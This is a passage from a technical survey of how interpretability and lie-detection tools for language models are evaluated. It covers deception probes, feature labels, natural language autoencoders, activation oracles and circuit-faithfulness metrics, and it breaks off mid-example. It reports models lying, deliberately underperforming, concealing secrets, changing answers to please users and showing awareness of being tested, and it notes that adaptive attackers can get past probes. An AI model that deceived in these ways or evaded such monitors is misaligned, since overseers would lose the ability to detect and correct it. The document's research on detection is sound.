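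Such failures may occur because the training lies were artificial. Many detectors learn from statements that a researcher wrote and presented as the model's own, and these might leave different traces from lies that the model composes itself. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by collecting lies that models had produced themselves in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?", using half of the types of lie for training and the other half for testing.

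Training raised the detectors' AUROC on familiar types of lie from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half of the test data, which had unfamiliar types, the detectors were barely better than the same models with a suitable prompt and no training. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't narrow the gap between the two halves.

The transfer that did occur was often superficial. A detector trained on false denials of ability in one task worked well on chess problems that a model had got wrong on purpose, but in both cases the model was pretending to be less able than it was. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost always missed deliberate underperformance. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

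These results might reflect the variety of behaviour labelled as lying as much as any weakness in the detectors. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues gave a model examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. The model picked the starred answer and justified it with a plausible argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. They labelled this a lie, but note that the model may have no access to the real reason for its choice. If so, this case and a lie about a known fact share no feature for a detector to find.

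Probes can also do well on some new datasets and badly on others. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), an early version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on ten deception datasets from other sources. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game where the prompt told the model to lie. On one part of MASK it was 0.374, which means that lies tended to score lower than honest answers.

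Probes trained on a portion of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These are also held-out scores, and each probe could have used any cue that separated lies from honest answers in its dataset. The scores therefore do not establish that the activations contain a clear signal of deception in every dataset and that the general probe merely used the wrong direction.

### A contest with two validation sets

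In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in the Aletheia's Quest contest. According to the contest page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent groups would prepare the datasets, and the final ranking would depend on the average AUROC over test datasets that the competitors never saw. During the month, teams could try their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, with models from three families.

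The same detector could score very differently on the two sets. EleutherAI reports the scores of the organisers' baselines. A language model that judged the transcript had an average AUROC of 0.96 on Iris and 0.56 on Notus. With one Qwen model, a baseline probe scored 0.99 on Iris and 0.48 on Notus, slightly worse than guessing. A team that had seen only Iris might have thought the problem was solved.

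In the track that allowed access to a model's activations, EleutherAI's entry scored 0.945 over both sets, and a team called SAIN overtook it on the last day with about 0.97. Teams could submit a new version every half hour, and EleutherAI's two researchers built and evaluated around 290 detector modules with the help of coding agents. That much selection made Iris and Notus part of the building process, so these are not clean test scores. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the ranking on the private test data, so the leaderboard doesn't show which detector generalised best.

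During the contest, the team had noticed that two versions near the top of the leaderboard could differ by only a few thousandths of AUROC yet behave quite differently on a new type of deception. It therefore assembled 28 more test sets, containing 6,168 examples in total, and called them the gauntlet. These included factual lies, denials of knowledge, hidden character traits, and agents that concealed what they had done.

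After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on the gauntlet. Each did very well on some of the datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, giving lies lower scores than honest answers. An inverted probe is more dangerous than a useless one because it gives lies its most reassuring scores. Reversing the probe's sign would fix it on that dataset but break it on those where it already worked, and a builder needs labelled examples to tell which datasets need the reversal.

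EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals that go with lying in some settings, but that the signals' role changes between settings. Its final entry used a single linear probe, and only for transcripts in which the model had used tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. Language models that read the text did most of the detection.

### Broader training and other remedies

Many of these failures may come from narrow training data rather than a limit on what probes can learn. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. Its probes for Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on a variety of styles, the probes had an average AUROC between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Kramár and colleagues had similar success with the attention probe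 they trained on long prompts.

Training on more varied data doesn't always improve results on unfamiliar data. Hopkins and colleagues combined datasets of different types of lie and found no improvement on types outside the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* reports mixed results when the amount of training data is held constant. Its middle-layer probe scored 0.46 after training on many datasets and 0.26 after training on a single dataset for the same task, but its attention-pattern probe scored 0.15 in both cases.

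One possible explanation for these cases is that varied training data helps when the test data differs in a way that already varied in training. A probe trained on several styles can learn to ignore style, even in styles absent from its training data. A detector trained on lies about facts and denials of ability doesn't necessarily learn what, if anything, these have in common with lies about one's own reasons. If so, broader training would be a good remedy for shifts that the builder can identify, but it might not help with others.

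Another remedy is to use several specialized probes instead of one general probe. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and trained a separate probe with each pair. The best specialized probe for each dataset beat the general one by 0.108 AUROC on average, and raised the score on the difficult part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. However, the researchers used the results on each dataset to pick its best probe. A company would have to choose before it knew what kind of deception it faced, and would probably gain less.

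Builders can also restrict which parts of a model's activations a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that Llama-3.1-8B probes limited to a small set of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, could do nearly as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Finding the right components is difficult. When a language model chose them by reading the examples that activated each one most and least, the method closed 78% of the gap between a general probe and one trained on the test source for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance. If the general probe had an AUROC of 0.60 and the one trained on the test source had 1.00, the method would score 0.91 on insider trading and 0.70 on underperformance.

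For malicious prompts, adding a short instruction before applying the probe recovers a little of the loss. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) placed an instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model that had little room to improve.

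The instruction could help without mentioning malice. On Llama, asking the model to sort messages into class "A" or class "B", with no explanation of either, gained 3.6 points, while adding an irrelevant remark about the ocean gained nothing. The averages don't show some large changes on individual datasets. An instruction to read the message carefully had almost no effect on Llama's average, because improvements on some datasets cancelled a fall from 83 to 63 on Mosscap.

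### Shifts outside the test suite

All of these tests depend on which datasets the researcher has. Fomin notes that leaving out one dataset will understate the accuracy gap in real use if the datasets were made in similar ways, and that the method doesn't measure how well a detector resists attackers who adapt to it. Someone trying to get past a probe will look for inputs on which it fails, and those inputs may be unlike any in a public benchmark.

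All the datasets in a collection can also share a cue, and holding some of them out won't reveal it. EleutherAI found such a cue in lie detection. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. The team then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, an apology and a statement that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the questions the model always got right and honest for the others.

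Three language models acting as judges distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although nothing in the reply could distinguish them. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted the group even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate which questions Gemma could answer, which works because language models learn from much the same text. A detector that relied on this could pass many tests on general knowledge and then fail on a lie about information that only the suspect model had, such as what it had done earlier in a task.

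The number of datasets also limits the conclusion. Each dataset is in effect one trial of how the tool performs on a new source, however many examples it contains. Suppose a detector works in 90% of the situations it will meet and fails in the rest. It would still pass all of 28 randomly drawn situations about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). A perfect record on a battery the size of EleutherAI's could therefore rule out a failure rate much above 10%, but not a lower one. Even that assumes random draws, but researchers test on datasets that someone has already thought to collect.

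## Feature labels that fit the examples but misdescribe the feature

A feature label's score, like a probe's, depends on which text the researcher tests it on. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes each label after reading a few dozen passages. The researcher then scores the label on other passages. A label can fit both sets of passages and still misdescribe most of the text on which the feature is active.

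### How automated labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their method has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and record how active the neuron is on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the passages on which the neuron is most active, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
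3. Score the description by giving it to GPT-4 with more passages and correlating its predicted activation for each token with the real one.

The result is the simulation score. It used ten passages per neuron, five containing some of its strongest activations and five chosen at random.

Most neurons scored badly, and only about 1,700 (0.6%) scored at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* course notes give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. Bills and colleagues reached an average of 0.718 in the same layer by replacing single neurons with directions adjusted to score higher.

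### Precision, recall and causal effect

Suppose a corpus contains a million passages, of which 2,000 mention dogs, 2,000 mention cats and 1,000 mention other pets. One feature has an activation of 10 on the dog passages, 4 on the cat passages, 2 on the other pet passages and 0 on the rest. Its strongest activations are all on dog passages, so the language model labels it "dogs". Another feature is active only on poodles, which appear in 100 of the dog passages. The language model might well label this one "dogs" too.

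The label "dogs" is too narrow for the pet feature and too broad for the poodle feature. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label. For the pet feature, "dogs" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, because 3,000 of the 5,000 passages that activate it are about other animals. For the poodle feature, the label has a precision of 5% and a recall of 100%.

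Suppose someone who knows only the label has to guess whether the feature is active on each test passage. The table shows how often we should expect a correct guess.

| Test passages | Pet feature | Poodle feature |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 most active, and 5 at random | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10 active, drawn in proportion to strength, and 10 random silent ones | 83% | about 100% |
| 10 active, drawn evenly, and 10 random silent ones | 70% | about 100% |
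| 10 about dogs, and 10 about unrelated subjects | 100% | 53% |

In the second row, dogs make up two-thirds of the active passages because passages with stronger activations are more likely to be drawn. The guesser gets those and the silent passages right but misses the other third of the active passages, so its average accuracy is 83%. The first three tests start from text that activates the feature, so they cannot reveal that the poodle feature does not activate on most dogs. A random silent passage would reveal this only if it mentioned another breed, and fewer than one in 500 do. The last test starts from the label's meaning and reveals this error, but it does not reveal that the feature in the second row also activates on cats.

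Precision and recall also don't measure the feature's causal effect. A feature could be active on exactly the passages about dogs, but steering with it could make the model write about vet bills or have no effect on the output.

Some recent papers use tests much like the one in the second row. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed to be easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini labels each neuron from the passages that activate it most, then uses the label to classify 20 held-out passages, ten that don't activate the neuron and ten drawn in proportion to activation strength. Accuracy averaged 86.6% over 100 neurons, against 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The same test was used on both models, so the difference is good evidence that the new model's neurons are easier to describe. The score is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the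 label "dogs" would score 83% on a feature for all pets.

Early work showed that label scores depend on the choice of passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels using only random passages and got significantly lower scores than with the usual mixture, though its features still beat the alternatives it compared them with.

### The best labels under a stricter test

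In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label.

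Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the text that fitted their labels, and half of the text that activated them did not fit. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about a Wednesday music class, but not on one about shopping on Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

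Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were no better. The correlation between the simulation score and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. The recall figure may also slightly understate the labels' quality, since it counts every activation above zero, however faint. Even so, these were the top 0.6% of the labels, and a user could not tell the good ones from the bad by their scores.

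Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the model uses the labelled neurons as their labels suggest. For example, if a set of neurons carries the year when GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is", copying their activations from a run with 2000 in the prompt should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and patched the neurons whose labels scored highest for each concept.

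On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Only the labels for numbers did better. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so choosing by label missed better candidates. Part of the problem may be that such concepts are spread over many neurons, since the researchers could not change the model's behaviour on any task by patching just one.

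Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to". The label "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings or all Italian food, so its precision and recall depend on which reading the tester chooses. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form descriptions with a small structured language. The resulting labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

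### Detection and fuzzing

Most researchers have since moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to label but much more numerous. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore developed cheaper ways to score labels in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. To label a feature, their system shows a language model 40 passages that activate it. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

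In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates at every token. In detection, it only predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens where the feature activates. Detection and fuzzing each cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, so researchers can afford to test more passages.

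The two scores can disagree in a useful way. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, but its label is "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but poorly on detection because nearly every English passage contains that word.

Paulo and colleagues scored each feature's label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Labels written from only the strongest passages were specific and good at ruling out text that didn't activate the feature, but they were less accurate on weaker activations, as the label "dogs" would be for the pet feature. Labels written from the whole range were more accurate on weaker activations, but some were too broad to mean much. A test limited to the strongest passages would not have revealed this trade-off.

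Labels that are too broad are harder to catch. EleutherAI notes that simulation scoring can favor them. If a feature is active on only some uses of the word "stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Detection scoring includes passages where the feature is inactive, but randomly chosen ones rarely fit the label closely enough to test it. If a feature for poodles is labeled "dogs", for example, the useful inactive passages would be about other breeds, such as spaniels. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

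As a check, people rated how well 81 labels matched the text that activated their features. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The raters judged labels only against text that activated the feature, so they could not notice when a label was too broad.

### Labels for random networks

A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a Llama model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

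With the largest model, the fuzzing AUROCs for random networks overlapped with those for the trained network. At smaller sizes, random networks did worse relative to trained ones. In a control where a word's embedding was random and different each time the word appeared, labels scored close to chance.

Labels may predict features well in the random-network control because even a random network normally gives each word the same starting numbers every time, and its layers pass much of this information on. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will predict its activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety.

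A random-model baseline measures how high a score can get from the text and the network's architecture alone. The labels may still be true, since the feature for "bank" is active on that word. Trained networks may also have richer features, which the average score fails to distinguish from single-word ones. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that a probe could accurately identify parts of speech on an untrained network. The result may not extend to every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

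### Describing what a feature does

The scores so far concern the inputs that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score concerns its effect on the output. They steer the model with the feature and measure how much easier the resulting text makes it for another language model to predict the label:

score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

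A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, and that output is easy to describe, so the researchers compare features only at the same intervention strength.

One feature made Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it. Across the features tested, fuzzing scores for labels written from a feature's inputs had a slight negative correlation with intervention scores for labels written from its effects. This suggests that some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a clear effect on the output. It does not mean that accurate input labels are bad guides to steering, because the two scores applied to different labels.

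Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether the same labels described both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One feature is active mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. A label based on only one of these facts would mislead, but together they suggest that the feature is about phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

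They compared the usual labels, written from the most active passages, with labels written from output words. To find these words, they either multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. Each label then took two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five.
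- For the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text, one from amplifying this feature and two from amplifying others, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The usual labels generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge picked the right text for 49% of the usual labels and 57% of those written from the word scores. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall, but reached only about 66% on the output test for this type of feature. The input test is also lenient, since the label "dogs" would pass it for the pet feature, and for the poodle feature if even one sentence mentioned a poodle.

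Among 100 features whose labels passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was more general than the input description. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. A label that passes an input test therefore often gives only part of the description needed to steer with the feature.

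Output descriptions can also correct the mistaken belief that no input activates a feature. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output words to write new prompts for a sample of dead features in Gemma 2, and activated 62% of those from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from its MLP layers. Some "dead" features therefore respond to inputs that the dataset lacked, but most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so this does not show that the features matter in ordinary text.

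A label can also fail on a new kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Because labels can fail in several ways, *FADE* (2025) scores each one on four measures, including the feature's causal role, and reports that methods built around a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

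### Natural language autoencoders

A newer group of tools skips the dictionary of features and describes an activation directly in sentences. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic consist of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of a few hundred words at most. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a small difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

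1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both models on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

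*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested how much this starting point matters, using Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote false statements about each text instead of sensible summaries, and the autoencoder was then trained in the usual way. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained autoencoder, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. The normally trained autoencoder was not much better, with 92.4% of its claims rated implausible, and its claims had become less plausible during training.

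The two versions probably scored so similarly because both quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on summaries of the last token explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's version. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 61% of the variance explained. According to the same article, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, as were 28% of those about particular names and 24% of those about details.

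Anthropic's researchers therefore treat the autoencoder's descriptions as hypotheses and check them against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This strongly supports the descriptions, because they led the researchers to predict something about files that the autoencoder had no access to.

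In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, instead. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

The researchers also checked some descriptions by steering. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the words about rabbits in the description with words about mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a toy task that rewarded even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give the odd number the user asked for. That edit didn't mention odd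 or even numbers, so it did more than push the model towards a word. However, steering partly tests the reconstructor, which might turn an edited sentence into an effective direction even if the original description was wrong. The researchers could not reproduce the toy behaviour through the public version of the model.

Nobody can check directly whether a model privately believes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief. Descriptions mentioned a test more often on evaluations than in real use and when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing. They generally mentioned one less often after the researchers rewrote test prompts to look realistic. The measure flagged only two of 50 transcripts from internal coding work, and both were about designing evaluations. It still missed cases. In a blackmail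 scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning. The measure can be used to compare one test with another, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time.

### Activation oracles and text inversion

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model hiding something?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on a broad mix of tasks and reported strong results, including on models with secrets that did not appear in the prompt. It also warned that the oracles were poorly calibrated and that its tests used models with narrow, artificial changes.

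*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 critique, tested the public oracles for Qwen3 and traced many of their apparent successes to what it calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near an activation, so the oracle can recover and paraphrase those words without detecting anything deeper about the model's state.

Suppose a model writes, "The user seems to prefer Lyon, so I'll say Lyon," and we ask an oracle why the model chose Lyon. "To please the user" is correct, but anyone could tell that from the sentence. The same answer would be more informative if the model had changed its choice to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user.

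The critique used tasks of this second kind, in which nearby text could not help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- It had to distinguish answers that a model had changed to suit the user from honest ones, when the reasoning never mentioned the user. It could not do so reliably.
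- It had to say what was confusing a model that was working on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. It could not.

Oracles are themselves language models, so they can also answer from general knowledge. In the critique's tests on subjects that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in tests of these oracles were too generic to check.

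Despite these results, oracles do appear to read some information from activations. The critique found that they could detect subtle steering before it affected the text, and could often pick from a list the right reason why a model changed its answer. Text inversion also cannot explain how an oracle recovers a secret that is absent from the text. The critique suggests that the faults can be fixed.

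Two comparisons would separate these explanations. Researchers can ask the oracle the same question without the activation, which shows how much it can guess. They can also give a language model the original text and no activations, which provides a baseline like Garg's for probes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made the second comparison and found that, on some existing tests, the activations added nothing to what was in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their quantitative tests of natural language autoencoders, so they use those tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

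The autoencoders do have the advantage that their output can't be influenced by a leading question. When an oracle is asked whether a model represents its user as Russian, its answer can be a guess based on the question, whereas a verbaliser has to mention nationality without being asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by ten percentage points.

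Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, gave the oracle activations from more layers and improved how it receives them. They describe the gains in ability as marginal, though the oracles became considerably easier to use. Specialised training can even make an oracle worse at detecting some concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle could become unable to detect particular concepts when it was trained on activations from a model that had been taught to use a secret word without revealing it. If the oracle failed to report a concept, an auditor who relied on it might conclude that the model was hiding nothing.

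## Circuit explanations and tests by causal intervention

The evidence for circuit explanations comes mainly from interventions, so it is causal. But a circuit's score on any test depends on the prompts used and on how the activations are changed.

### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The paper explains how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

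A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching called path patching:

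1. Run the model on an IOI prompt, and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated and there is no right answer.
2. Pick one head and copy its output from the three-name run into the IOI run, but only along its direct route to a chosen later part of the model, such as the final logits.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, averaged over many prompts.

They began at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to. Four other heads steered the name movers' attention away from "John". Those four depended on heads that detect a repeated name. The model thus finds the names, discounts the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

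The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group lowers the right answer's score, and another, the backup name movers, takes over only if an ablation removes the usual name movers. Wang and colleagues also checked some of these roles separately. When they fed a name's internal representation through a name mover, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

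### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same sentence template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

The circuit alone had an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Later studies often allow for what the model would score with everything ablated:

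faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

If the fully ablated model scored 0, the circuit's faithfulness would still be 87%. If it scored 1, faithfulness would be (3.10 − 1)/(3.56 − 1), or 82%.

A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit matches the model, but scores can be higher. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348% for one circuit in a small model and 7% for a circuit in a larger model. Barez and colleagues warn that such scores can also be very large when the denominator is close to zero.

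Even a perfect score can miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of components K from both the circuit and the full model:

incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the full model without K|

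This should be small for every choice of K within the circuit. In the two-route example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with no route, but the full model still uses the other one.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The incompleteness was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. When they built sets one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible, it rose as high as 3.09, not far below the full model's original logit difference. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The sets found this way usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

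Minimality requires that a circuit contain no irrelevant components. A component passes if it makes a clear difference after some other set of components is removed. Testing each component with everything else in place would make each of the two routes look unnecessary, because the other would still be present. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

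Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup name movers and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the circuit they preferred. A researcher who chose by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete explanation. Removing random sets of heads was enough to reveal that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the search for the worst sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

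Barez and colleagues define two related scores:

sufficiency = score with everything outside the circuit ablated / full model score

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit ablated / full model score)

Redundancy can make necessity misleading. Ablating all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so their necessity score is 0.05, although they are mainly responsible for producing the name in an ordinary run. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

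### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the IOI circuit while varying one choice at a time.

| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
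| Replace activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing one average by another | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

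The last row of the table changes only how the results are averaged, not the experiment. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for the individual prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

A circuit can get a good average score by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others. In those single-prompt results, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Someone who wants to know whether a model will behave safely on a particular prompt needs the spread and the worst cases as well as the average. Miller and colleagues recommend testing both average and worst-case performance.

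Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the connection's activation with one from another input, the position information survives, so the circuit doesn't have to include the connection. If they set the activation to zero, the information is lost, so the circuit has to include it.

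This had affected an earlier comparison of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. The reference circuit was defined using zero ablation, but the algorithms replaced activations with those from other inputs, so they were penalized for leaving out connections like this one. When the reference circuit was defined using the same replacement method as the algorithms, all three recovered it perfectly. The IOI circuit is also limited by its ablation method, which leaves in place the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, but not why it outputs a name at all.

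### Dormant pathways

Researchers also patch single directions within an activation to try to find exactly where a model stores a piece of information. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction until patching it changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

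Their simplest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. For an input x, its activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ passes the input on to the output. h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input.

Now run the network on 1, which gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We patch from the second run into the first along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. Patching replaces the activation's component along v and leaves the rest alone:

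(1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

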